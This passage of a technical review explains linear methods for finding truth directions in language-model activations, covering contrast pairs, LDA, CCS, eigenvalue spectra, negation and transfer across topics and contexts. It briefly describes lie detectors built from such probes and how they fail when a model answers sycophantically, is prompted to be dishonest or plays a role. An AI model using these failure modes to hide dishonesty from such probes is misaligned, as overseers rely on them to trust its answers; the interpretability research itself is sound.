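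Wu and colleagues suggest keeping at least enough components to explain about 90% of the variance, but stopping before the smallest retained variance becomes tiny compared with the largest. They tested the method on digits superimposed on photographs of grass and on gene activity in single cells, but not on language models.

The guarantee for PCA++ would only partly apply to contrast pairs. The theory requires the background to be independent between the two members of a pair. Topic isn't, although this doesn't harm the ranking because topic's score is negative. A more serious limit is that every feature that reverses between the members counts as signal. The theorem covers how well PCA++ recovers the subspace that truth and sentiment span together, but not which direction in that subspace is truth.

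### Accuracy on language models

Schouten and Bloem compared the ratio and the difference on all nine datasets at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. The accuracies are in per cent.

| Dataset | Ratio, answer | Difference, answer | Ratio, period | Difference, period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 94 | 93 |
| Translations | 98 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 93 | 93 |
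| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 87 | 88 | 89 |
| EntailmentBank | 86 | 84 | 90 | 89 |
| SNLI | 73 | 82 | 87 | 87 |
| COPA | 52 | 53 | 47 | 48 |
| RTE | 50 | 50 | 56 | 58 |

In 17 of the 18 comparisons, the two objectives' accuracies are within two points of each other, so ignoring variance did little harm here. This model's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so on any dataset with no more than 4,096 pairs, many directions achieve a perfect ratio, and the ratio can't distinguish truth from the others. Accuracies this high would then also depend on how the computation breaks the tie, such as by discarding directions with very little variance.

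The exception is SNLI at the answer token, where the ratio reached 73% and the difference 82%. Difference PCA, which gives variance the most weight of the three, reached 77%, so accuracy was highest at the intermediate setting. Truth also ranks first only at intermediate settings in the four-feature example, but one dataset at one layer can't establish a pattern. On this evidence, the variance-difference objective is the more practical default without labels, because it did about as well as the ratio or better and doesn't require choosing κ or the number of components to keep. The ratio is worth trying when a few unrelated features dominate the variance and there are enough pairs to estimate S reliably.

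## Comparing with the directions that labels give: linear discriminant analysis

With labels, the simplest way to find a truth direction is to subtract the average activation of false statements from the average activation of true ones. This gives the mean-difference direction. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) adjusts this direction for how activations vary within each class. Either could serve as a benchmark for the unlabelled methods, but they have different strengths.

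### Deriving the discriminant

Write δ for the mean difference and V for the within-class covariance matrix, which is the covariance of the activations after subtracting from each one the mean of its own class. Along a direction w, the two class means lie w'δ apart and the variance within the classes is w'Vw. LDA maximises

(w'δ)² / w'Vw.

The numerator equals w'(δδ')w, so this is a generalized eigenvalue problem with A = δδ' and B = V:

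δ(δ'w) = λVw.

The term in brackets is a number, so the left-hand side is a multiple of δ whatever w is. Vw must therefore point along δ, which gives

w ∝ V⁻¹δ.

If the scores within each class follow a normal distribution, the AUROC along w depends only on r, the distance between the class means divided by the within-class standard deviation. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) gives the textbook formula, Φ(r/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. LDA maximises r, so no other direction has a higher AUROC. If the classes have the same size and spread, a threshold halfway between the means has an accuracy of Φ(r/2).

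Logistic regression is a more common way to use labels than LDA. Marks and Tegmark prove that it finds the LDA direction if the classes are normally distributed with equal covariances and the data are unlimited. The two directions can differ when there are fewer examples than dimensions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the separation of the classes along the mean difference correlated strongly with their separation along a logistic-regression direction, but not significantly with that along the LDA direction. Results for logistic regression are therefore only indirect evidence about LDA.

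### Classifying and intervening

Suppose activations have two coordinates, with mean (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones. The content of a statement moves its activation along (0.6, 0.8), with variance 4, whether or not the statement is true. Noise adds variance 0.25 in every direction. The within-class covariance matrix V has rows (1.69, 1.92) and (1.92, 2.81).

The mean difference points along (1, 0). The within-class standard deviation in that direction is √1.69 = 1.3 and each mean is 1 away from the threshold, so the accuracy is Φ(1/1.3), or 78%. LDA gives a vector proportional to (2.81, −1.92), tilted 34 degrees from the mean difference. This tilt makes it almost perpendicular to the content direction, so content hardly affects the scores and the accuracy rises to 95%.

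The mean difference is still the direction in which an activation moves when only a statement's truth changes. Schouten and Bloem make this distinction between a classifying direction, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the classes, and an intervening direction, along which we would shift an activation to make the model treat a false statement as true. The two directions are the same if the other features are at right angles to truth, but they differ in this example.

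Intervening with the LDA vector would therefore also change the content. If we scale the vector so that adding it moves the average false statement's LDA score to that of the average true statement, the shift is (1.36, −0.93). This combines a change of 2.06 along the truth direction with a change of −1.16 along the content direction, which is more than half a standard deviation of content.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses an identity from neuroimaging to convert the first kind of direction into the second. Multiplying the LDA vector, V⁻¹δ, by the total covariance matrix of the activations gives a vector in the direction of δ. This works because the total covariance is V plus a multiple of δδ', and both terms turn V⁻¹δ into a multiple of δ.

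LDA's advantage over the mean difference depends on the new statements varying in the same ways as the old ones. If the content direction moves to (−0.6, 0.8) in new data, the old LDA vector is no longer perpendicular to it, and LDA's accuracy falls to 66% while the mean difference stays at 78%. If content doesn't vary at all in the new data, LDA reaches 95% and the mean difference 98%.

### Accuracy and transfer in language models

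Marks and Tegmark accounted for this trade-off by using the LDA correction to classify held-out statements from the dataset they had fitted the probe to, and the plain mean difference for statements from other datasets. On LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, the mean difference transferred about as well as logistic regression and CCS, but it did worse on the 7B model.

The mean difference also transferred better than LDA in a comparison of probes across 18 datasets on Llama-2-13b-chat, although LDA was more accurate on the dataset it was trained on. The probe that generalised best used the mean difference and recovered 92.8% of the accuracy that probes could reach by training on each dataset directly. However, each probe had only 400 training questions, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix with thousands of rows. LDA's poor transfer could therefore come from estimation error as well as from real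 changes in the covariance.

Other results support the correction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared the mean difference, LDA and logistic regression on Llama-3.3-70B, using statements that were true by definition, fact, logic, fiction or ethics. They chose logistic regression because it transferred best between these kinds of truth. They averaged activations over all tokens of a statement, which may have made the nuisance variation more similar across datasets.

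Whether a probe transfers should depend on how the new data vary. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte tested this by comparing each probe with one trained on the new data. Their measure, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. On truthfulness datasets it explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 44%. The measure's share fell to 79% when the probe trained on the new data was a mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, after the content direction moves, the old LDA vector's scores have a correlation of 0.46 with those of a refitted LDA vector, and the mean difference's scores have a correlation of 0.72.

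### Which direction changes the output

In their intervention experiments, Marks and Tegmark compared how strongly different directions change the model's answers. They asked the model whether statements about the meanings of Spanish words were true, adding a probe's direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracting it at the end of true ones. An effect of 0 means the output didn't change, and 1 means the model labelled a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true statements, or the reverse. The table gives the effects for probes trained on statements about cities and their negations.

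| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

The three probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy doesn't explain the differences in their effects. In the smaller model, the mean difference had by far the largest effect. In the larger model its advantage was smaller, and it disappeared when the intervention was meant to make the model treat true statements as false. The experiment didn't include LDA.

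A large effect doesn't prove that a direction represents truth, either. The mean difference between texts with likely and unlikely last words had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model, although it classified truth poorly. Likely statements tend to be true in the Spanish dataset, which might explain part of these effects.

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions between the two extremes. They computed

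w ∝ (V + λI)⁻¹δ

for a range of λ. A very large λ gives the mean difference, and a smaller one gives more weight to the covariance. With fewer examples than dimensions, V has no inverse, and letting λ go to zero doesn't give LDA. The result approaches the part of δ that lies outside the span of the within-class deviations, along which the training examples of each class don't vary at all.

They tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with labelled answers from TruthfulQA and with positive and negative reviews. Classification worked best when λ was close to the average within-class variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For steering, they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. The best values of λ were 10 to 316 times the average variance, which give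 directions much closer to the mean difference. On TruthfulQA, the direction at the average variance changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

However, in one control experiment that used the same text format for classification and steering, the direction at the average variance steered Gemma 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference had lost two thirds of its effect. The best steering direction still had a larger λ than the best classifier. The finding that the best directions for classification and steering differ is therefore better supported than the claim that the mean difference always steers best.

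A direction that classifies many kinds of truth may not steer well. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted one general direction to several kinds of truth together and other directions to one kind each. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, by 0.07 in log-probability, while the single-kind directions raised it by 0.05 on average. The researchers suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with variation related to sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes).

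### Treating each question as a class

LDA works with any number of classes, and they don't have to be "true" and "false". We can make each question its own class, containing only the two texts of its contrast pair, without knowing the answers.

Each text lies half the pair's difference away from the pair's mean, so the within-class covariance is (S − M)/4. The pair's mean is half its sum, so the covariance between classes is (S + M)/4. LDA ranks directions by the ratio

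w'(S + M)w / w'(S − M)w.

The first direction best distinguishes the questions from each other. In the four-feature example, that direction is topic, with a ratio of 5.7. The last direction has the smallest ratio, and hence the greatest variance of differences relative to sums, so it solves the variance-ratio objective. The unlabelled method is therefore an LDA that uses the questions as labels, rather than truth, and takes the last direction instead of the first.

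Relevant component analysis, a method from image recognition described in *Learning a Mahalanobis Metric from Equivalence Constraints* (Bar-Hillel, Hertz and colleagues, 2005), uses the same idea. It starts from small groups of points known to share a class, even if the class itself is unknown. For example, faces in nearly the same place in consecutive film frames probably belong to the same actor. The method computes the covariance within these groups and rescales the data so that directions with much within-group variation count for less. In photographs of faces, that variation comes mostly from lighting, which is irrelevant to identifying the person. In contrast pairs, the within-group variation includes truth, so we need the opposite end of the ranking.

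Bar-Hillel and colleagues also show that, for normally distributed data, using groups of only two points at most doubles the variance of each entry in the estimated covariance matrix, compared with knowing that all the points share a class. The rescaling amplifies faint noise, as the variance ratio does, so they first reduce the data with PCA if there are more dimensions than pairs.

An eigenvalue method can also use labels directly. EleutherAI added a term to difference PCA, the covariance matrix of two points, which are the average true activation and the average false one. The top eigenvector of this term alone is the mean difference.

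### When only truth flips

The model of yes/no pairs used earlier to explain centring makes it possible to compare the labelled and unlabelled directions exactly. Without the effects of the answer words, and with noise added, it becomes

x+ = c + st + noise

x− = c − st + noise,

where c is the shared content, s is again +1 or −1 depending on which text is true, and t is now half the offset between a true text and a false one. The mean difference is therefore 2t. Assume that s takes both values equally often and is independent of content, and that the noise is independent in the two texts. Write Γ for the covariance of the content and Σ for that of the noise. The covariances of the differences and sums are then

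S − M = 4tt' + 2Σ

S + M = 4Γ + 2Σ.

The variance-ratio direction maximises the ratio of the first to the second. If the largest ratio is ρ, it satisfies

(4tt' + 2Σ)w = ρ(4Γ + 2Σ)w.

Moving the noise terms to the right gives

4t(t'w) = [4ρΓ + 2(ρ − 1)Σ]w.

The left-hand side is a multiple of t, just as it was a multiple of δ in the derivation of LDA. Dividing by 4ρ and solving for w gives

w ∝ (Γ + kΣ)⁻¹t, with k = (ρ − 1) / 2ρ.

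If the differences vary more than the sums along at least one direction, ρ is above 1 and k lies between 0 and 1/2. With labels, the within-class covariance is Γ + Σ, so LDA has the same form with k = 1.

The unlabelled objective thus corrects fully for content but gives noise less than half its proper weight, because noise adds equally to the sums and the differences. The two directions agree if there is no noise and Γ is invertible, or if there is no content. In the two-coordinate example, k is about 0.42, and the resulting direction is less than two degrees from the LDA direction and has nearly the same accuracy.

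The same steps give the other two unlabelled solutions. The variance-difference objective uses −M, which equals 2(tt' − Γ), and its solution is (Γ + λI)⁻¹t, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of tt' − Γ. This solution has a ridge, λI, in place of the noise covariance. Difference PCA gives (λI − Σ)⁻¹t, where λ is half the largest eigenvalue of S − M. This solution does not depend on content, and it leans towards noisy directions rather than away from them. If the noise is strong enough in some direction, difference PCA can return that direction instead of the truth direction.

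The next table gives the results for the two-coordinate example, with accuracies in per cent. The last column is the accuracy when the probe only has to pick the true text in each pair.

| Method | Tilt from t | Single texts | Single texts, content moved | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA, with labels | 34° | 95 | 66 | 99.0 |
| Variance ratio | 36° | 95 | 66 | 98.9 |
| Variance difference | 31° | 94 | 67 | 99.3 |
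| Mean difference, with labels | 0° | 78 | 78 | 99.8 |
| Difference PCA | 0° | 78 | 78 | 99.8 |

Difference PCA matches the mean difference here because the noise is the same in every direction. Both do best on pairs, because the content cancels and tilting the direction away from content only loses some of the truth signal. The best direction for pairs is Σ⁻¹t, which in this example is t. High accuracy on pairs therefore doesn't show whether a probe can judge a single statement.

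The comparison also depends on the labelled method's input. Mallen and colleagues note that CCS and difference PCA are not directly comparable with labelled probes that use only activations from the end of the question. To make the comparison fairer, they also fitted labelled probes to the activations of both texts in each pair, joined into one vector.

In this model, unlabelled pairs can also supply a direction for intervening. Schouten and Bloem observe that their eigenvalue problems return a single vector for both purposes, and they leave finding separate vectors to future work. Multiplying the variance-ratio direction by S − M, as in the neuroimaging identity, gives a multiple of t plus a contribution from the noise. In the example, the multiplication brings the direction from 36 degrees away from t to within five degrees.

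All these formulas assume that truth is the only feature that flips between the two texts. Suppose sentiment also flips, along a direction g, and is unrelated to which text is true. With labels, sentiment counts as variation within each class, so it adds gg' to V and the LDA direction moves away from g. If there are no labels, sentiment adds 4gg' to the covariance of the differences, just as truth adds 4tt', and the direction found by the objective moves towards g.

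## Reading the eigenvalues when several features change at once

If sentiment flips along with truth between the two texts of a pair, the direction found by an unlabelled objective shifts towards sentiment. Each run of CCS returns only one vector, which doesn't show that this has happened. An eigenvalue problem returns a full set of directions with a score for each, and these scores, called the spectrum, can show that more than one feature flips.

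### What a spectrum shows

For the variance-difference objective, the spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of −M. A large positive eigenvalue means the two members' scores strongly oppose each other along its eigenvector, and a negative one means they agree. The four-feature example has eigenvalues of 3.2 for sentiment, 1.8 for truth, 0.02 for the faint feature and −14 for topic. One has to compare the positive eigenvalues with each other. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues, as users of ordinary PCA often do to get a share of the variance, makes no sense here because the sum is about −9.

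Schouten and Bloem plotted the ten largest eigenvalues for each of their nine datasets at the answer token. If the pairs isolate one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it is for Amazon reviews. Two eigenvalues stand out on COPA, and the spectrum is even flatter on SNLI. On the datasets with flatter spectra, the accuracy of CCS depended on its random start.

There is no fixed threshold for "far above the rest". You can get a reference point by matching each x+ with the x− of a random other question and recomputing the eigenvalues. Any large positive values that remain come from sampling error.

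The eigenvalues of the variance ratio lie between −1 and 1, which makes them easier to compare across datasets, but they are useless when there are few pairs. In the earlier case of 600 pairs, the ratio is exactly 1 in the 599 dimensions where the two scores in every pair cancel and exactly −1 in the other 599, whatever the texts are about.

### When two eigenvalues are equal

Take two eigenvectors of −M with eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂, and a unit vector w in their plane, at an angle θ to the first. Its score is

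−w'Mw = λ₁cos²θ + λ₂sin²θ.

If the eigenvalues are equal, every θ gives the same score. The data then determine only the plane, and the software returns an arbitrary pair of perpendicular vectors in it.

Suppose truth and sentiment lie along perpendicular directions, and one text in each pair scores 1 and the other −1 along each direction. The true text is the more positive one in half the pairs. The difference between the two scores includes noise with a standard deviation of 1. Every direction in the next table has an eigenvalue of 2.

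| Angle from truth | Pairs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 0° | 98% |
| 30° | 88% |
| 45° | 75% |
| 60° | 61% |
| 90° (sentiment) | 50% |

Exact ties are rare in real data, but near ties cause much the same trouble. Sampling error adds an off-diagonal entry ε to the matrix, which turns the first eigenvector by an angle θ given by

tan 2θ = 2ε / (λ₁ − λ₂).

With 600 pairs, ε is typically about 0.1 in this example. An entry of that size turns the first eigenvector by 32 degrees if the eigenvalues are 2 and 1.9, but by only 6 degrees if they are 2 and 1. The direction therefore depends more on the gap to the next eigenvalue than on the eigenvalue's own size.

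The CCS loss differs between these directions because its confidence term depends on the score of each pair as well as on the variance. At 45 degrees, truth and sentiment cancel in half the pairs, and the probe gives both texts in those pairs a probability of 0.5. Without noise, and with a w of length 3, the loss is 0.125 at 45 degrees and 0.002 along either truth or sentiment. CCS thus has two equally good solutions, and which one it finds depends on the random start. This could explain why its accuracy varied most on the datasets with flat spectra.

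### The COPA dataset

Each COPA prompt describes an event and gives two choices, and the task is to pick the more likely cause or effect. The two texts in a pair differ only in their ending, which is "choice 1" in one and "choice 2" in the other. The first eigenvector of the variance-difference objective was only 53% accurate on COPA.

To find out what the direction represented, Schouten and Bloem looked at the prompts with the most extreme scores. Choices that describe something bad scored high, and those that describe something good scored low. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the choice in which the guests go hungry scored 3.2 and the one in which they are gracious scored −2.3. In a prompt about a smoke alarm going off, the choice about burning dinner scored 3.1 and the one about lighting a candle scored −2.2. The bad choice is the wrong answer to the first question but the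 right answer to the second. It is the sensible answer in three of the ten strongly scoring prompts that the paper prints. When neither choice is emotionally charged, as with a crying baby who either crawls to its mother or gets picked up, both scores are near zero.

The numerals "1" and "2" have no sentiment of their own, so the model must have carried the sentiment from the description of the choice to the answer token. Someone who checked only the words that differ between the two texts would have missed the problem.

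The second eigenvector predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, and the best of the 30 CCS runs reached 68%. The two-point lead is too small to matter, and picking either the second eigenvector or the best run requires labels. Still, the result shows that a usable direction was present and that it ranked second under the objective. Schouten and Bloem conclude that this direction probably represents truth, though at 70% accuracy it could also be a mixture of truth and something else.

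COPA may not be the only such case. On RTE at the answer token, the first component of difference PCA reached 49% and the second 68%, while the best CCS run reached 61%. On SNLI, the first and third components both reached 77%, while the best CCS run reached 90%. These two components probably each contained part of the truth signal, so neither was the best direction on its own.

### Why a clear first eigenvalue doesn't name the feature

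A flat spectrum is a useful warning, but a clear first eigenvalue is weaker evidence that the pairs isolate truth. The eigenvalue measures only how strongly something reverses, so it could correspond to sentiment, a distractor inserted by an experimenter, or a blend of features.

In the example of equal strengths, let c be the correlation between truth and sentiment across the pairs. −M has 2 on its diagonal and 2c elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 2(1 + c) and 2(1 − c). If the true text is also the more positive one in 80% of pairs, c is 0.6 and the eigenvalues are 3.2 and 0.8. The first is four times the second, but its eigenvector gives truth and sentiment equal weight. This direction classifies 90% of the original pairs correctly, but only 75% of new pairs in which truth and sentiment are unrelated. If the true text is always the more positive one, the second eigenvalue is zero. The spectrum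 looks ideal, but the pairs contain no information to separate the two features.

Blends also arise when the features are unrelated but their directions overlap. Let t and g be unit vectors for truth and sentiment, so that

−M = 2(tt' + gg').

Multiplying this matrix by t + g gives 2(1 + t'g)(t + g), and multiplying it by t − g gives 2(1 − t'g)(t − g), so the eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two directions. If t and g are 60 degrees apart, the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, and the first eigenvector lies 30 degrees from each feature. The eigenvectors of −M are always perpendicular, so they can't match two features that aren't. The variance ratio can give directions that aren't perpendicular, so it can separate such features if one reverses more reliably than the other and there is little other noise.

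### Truth and polarity

The same algebra explains why truth probes fitted to affirmative statements often misclassify negated ones. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) traced this failure to a two-dimensional subspace in which true and false statements separate. One direction separates them the same way whether or not they contain a negation, while the other separates them in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements.

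Let s be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

s·t_G + sp·t_P,

where t_G is the general direction and t_P the polarity-dependent one. The product sp is 1 when the claim would be true without the negation. For "Paris is not in France", both s and p are −1, so sp is 1. A probe fitted to affirmative statements finds t_G + t_P, while one fitted to negated statements finds t_G − t_P. The product of these two vectors is |t_G|² − |t_P|². If the polarity-dependent part is the longer one, the affirmative probe tends to score false negated statements above true ones.

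Bürger and colleagues found this structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. They used the general direction to build a lie detector that was 95% accurate on simple lies and 82% on more realistic ones. Fitting the detector requires labels for both truth and polarity. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), the procedure fits a truth direction by least squares and a polarity direction by logistic regression, then trains a small classifier on the two scores.

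*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports the failure in Qwen2.5-1.5B, in a test that stated each fact in four forms, true or false and affirmative or negated. An axis fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction t_G reached 0.954. The affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine of −0.415. If these two directions have equal length, |t_P|² is about 2.4 times |t_G|².

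That ratio predicts what happens without labels. If half the pairs differ along one unit vector and half along another, with a cosine of c between them, the eigenvalues of the uncentred differences are proportional to 1 + c and 1 − c. With c = −0.415, the larger eigenvalue belongs to the difference of the two directions, which is t_P. When Vicidomini ran the SVD on a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs, the top component was close to t_P, as predicted, with a cosine of 0.959, compared with 0.157 for t_G. The paper calls t_P the polarity direction, but it indicates whether the claim would be true without any negation, not whether the statement contains one.

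The balance between the two directions changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers t_G had the larger share. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional subspace as a stage in the computation rather than a universal property of truth directions. Equal shares are close to the worst case for an unlabelled method, because two equal eigenvalues leave the direction undetermined.

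Schouten and Bloem turned the problem into a design. For each city, they wrote four statements that affirm or deny that it lies in the right or a wrong country:

| Statement | Truth | Polarity | Truth without the negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms the right country | + | + | + |
| Affirms a wrong country | − | + | − |
| Denies the right country | − | − | + |
| Denies a wrong country | + | − | − |

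The four statements form six pairs, and each of the three properties differs in exactly four of them, so the design weights the properties equally. Adding the four activations cancels any property with two pluses and two minuses. To extend the variance-difference objective to this case, we subtract the covariance matrices of the four groups from that of the sum and look for the directions with the most negative eigenvalues. All four groups must be centred on one shared mean, because truth and polarity are constant within each group and centring the groups separately would remove both.

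On held-out cities in Llama-2-7B, the first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by whether the claim would be true without the negation, and the third separated them by polarity. The eigenvectors would have been perpendicular with any data, and there could be at most three because four points can't differ in more than three dimensions. But nothing guaranteed that the directions would match these three properties so cleanly or still work on new cities. General truth came first here, while t_P came first in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the ranking depends on the model, the layer or both.

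Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure on negations to the model's abilities. They fitted probes to affirmative statements on six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success and probed only one layer of each model. They used layer 12 for Llama-2-7B, while Schouten and Bloem found a general truth direction at layer 16 of the same model. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from the layer at which t_G overtakes t_P.

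### Polarity-aware CCS

Sadiekh and colleagues use negation to test a finished probe. Their polarity-aware CCS trains an ordinary CCS probe on statements followed by "Yes" or "No", then compares its outputs on a safe statement and its harmful counterpart. Write y₁ and n₁ for the outputs on the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and y₂ and n₂ for those on the harmful one. The contradiction score mentioned earlier is

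y₁y₂ + n₁n₂.

The score is 0.77 when the outputs are 0.85 and 0.15 for one statement and 0.88 and 0.12 for the other. It is 0.20 when they are 0.92 and 0.08 for one and 0.14 and 0.86 for the other. A probe that followed t_P would ignore the negation and get a high score, so the test checks for the relevant failure.

The second measure, polar consistency, is based on the idea that accepting a statement should be equivalent to rejecting its opposite:

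½[(y₁ − n₂)² + (n₁ − y₂)²].

It takes a minus sign if the probe prefers the safe statement with one answer word and the harmful statement with the other. The ideal value is zero. The 16 models had 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In the larger ones, replacing "not" with "ttt" changed polar consistency by 0.274 on average, but including freely rephrased pairs changed it by only 0.030.

Both measures also depend on how confident the probe is. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has a polar consistency of zero, which is perfect, and a contradiction score of 0.5. Among layers of the larger models with at least 75% accuracy, the median contradiction score was 0.41, not much lower than 0.5. Tripling the length of w can turn outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.77 and 0.23, which lowers the contradiction score from 0.48 to 0.35 without changing any answer. The probes also separated harmful statements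 from safe ones, so they may have followed social acceptability rather than factual truth.

### Differences between topics

Truth directions can also differ between topics, so a spectrum may have several large eigenvalues even if only truth flips. For two equally common topics whose truth directions have a cosine of 0.5, the eigenvalues are in a ratio of 3 to 1, and the first eigenvector lies 30 degrees from each. Fitting each topic separately and comparing the top directions would show whether this has happened.

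Vicidomini measured how mixing material affects the single axis. On pairs from one collection of facts, the axis had an AUROC of 0.792, compared with 0.854 for a labelled probe that could use every dimension. When the pairs also included questions about common misconceptions, the axis fell to 0.638, while the probe fell only to 0.841. The probe's result shows that the information was still present, but less of it lay along one direction.

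Researchers disagree about how different these directions are. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. Probes transferred between datasets of general factual questions, but not between these and biology or mathematics. Most cosines between the probes' directions were below 0.5. Even the best combination of the other six probes did worse on a dataset than the probe trained on that dataset. "Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results, because random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have cosines of about 0.02. The probes also classified the model's answers rather than statements given to it, and may have detected how hard each kind of question is.

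Ying and colleagues found more transfer with statements. Probes trained on any one of their five kinds of truth worked on the other four. But the probes did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model had changed its answer to please the user or had been prompted to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so poor transfer between two datasets doesn't prove that the datasets have no direction in common.

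They also removed the jointly trained direction from the activations, fitted a new one, and repeated the process. The first five directions all classified every kind of truth well. This count may overstate the number of separate truth features, because removing a classifier's direction removes the whole difference between the class means only if the direction is parallel to that difference. In the earlier two-coordinate example, removing the LDA direction would leave more than half of the mean difference.

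Tasks that need intermediate steps are harder still. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements that count how many of two cities lie in a country. Its AUROC was 0.57 on statements about five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city statements. The prompt matters too. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts, which rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge correctness.

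### Differences between contexts

A probe's output should depend somewhat on context, since whether "The children are wet" is true depends on which picture it describes. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed a premise before a statement and measured how much the probe's output changed. They also tried unrelated premises and strings of random characters, which shouldn't affect the answer. The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but often also to irrelevant ones.

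In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the angle between a statement's truth vectors with and without context in four models. Each vector is the difference between the activations for a true and a false completion. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most similar in the middle layers. The angle was larger when the context contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed. Because each angle comes from a single statement, noise will push it towards 90 degrees, so the early layers may contain little truth signal rather than one that points in a different direction.

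The position of a lie in a conversation also matters. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes trained on statements or short conversations did very poorly on longer conversations where the lie came before the end. Adding a fixed closing sentence that asked the model to think about truth and lies improved the results considerably.

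Lampinen and colleagues found that context could reverse the direction. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, false answers scored above true ones along a labelled factuality direction. They added such prompts to the direction's training data to make it more robust, but during a conversation about the model's consciousness, it still reversed for questions on that subject. Replaying a conversation written by another model had a similar effect, while a science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker one. The model may represent what is true for the role it is playing. Pairs read without the conversation can't reveal such a reversal, however clear their first eigenvalue is.

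## Testing whether the direction found is truth

A clear first eigenvalue or a low CCS loss shows that some feature reverses between the two texts of a pair. Burns and colleagues argued that few features in a language model would reverse consistently in this way, so truth should be easy to pick out among them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that every yes/no property of the questions can give the lowest possible CCS loss, and they built datasets on which CCS and difference PCA found a property other than truth.

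### Any yes/no property has a perfect probe

Let h be any rule that gives each question the value 1 or 0, such as whether the question has an even number of words. Define a probe that outputs p+ = h for the first text of the pair and p− = 1 − h for the second. Its loss is

consistency = (h + (1 − h) − 1)² = 0

confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

The confidence term is zero because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. CCS answers a question by averaging p+ and 1 − p−, which gives h, so this probe answers "Yes" exactly when h is 1. A real probe can only approach zero loss, since σ never outputs exactly 0 or 1.

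A second theorem shows that any probe can be converted into one that gives any chosen set of target answers with exactly the same loss. The conversion replaces p+ with 1 − p+ and p− with 1 − p− wherever the probe's answer differs from the target. This changes the sign of p+ + p− − 1 but not its square. The symmetric confidence term also stays the same, because it treats p and 1 − p alike.

The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. With few pairs, a linear probe can fit any labelling of the training data, by the counting argument for the variance ratio. On new questions, it can match h only if the activations contain a direction that gives h for one text and the opposite for the other. Experiments are needed to determine which properties have such directions and which of these properties a method tends to pick out.

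In a related argument, Levinstein and Herrmann argue that requiring probabilities to be coherent can't isolate truth. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always one, and the same holds for any other property in place of common belief.

Common belief is a more serious rival to truth than the combination "true and commonly believed". If few people believe a true statement, neither it nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so a probe for that combination would give both texts a low probability and have a high consistency loss. A probe for common belief alone would not have this problem, because people who reject a statement usually accept its negation. It would also agree with truth on every question where most people are right.

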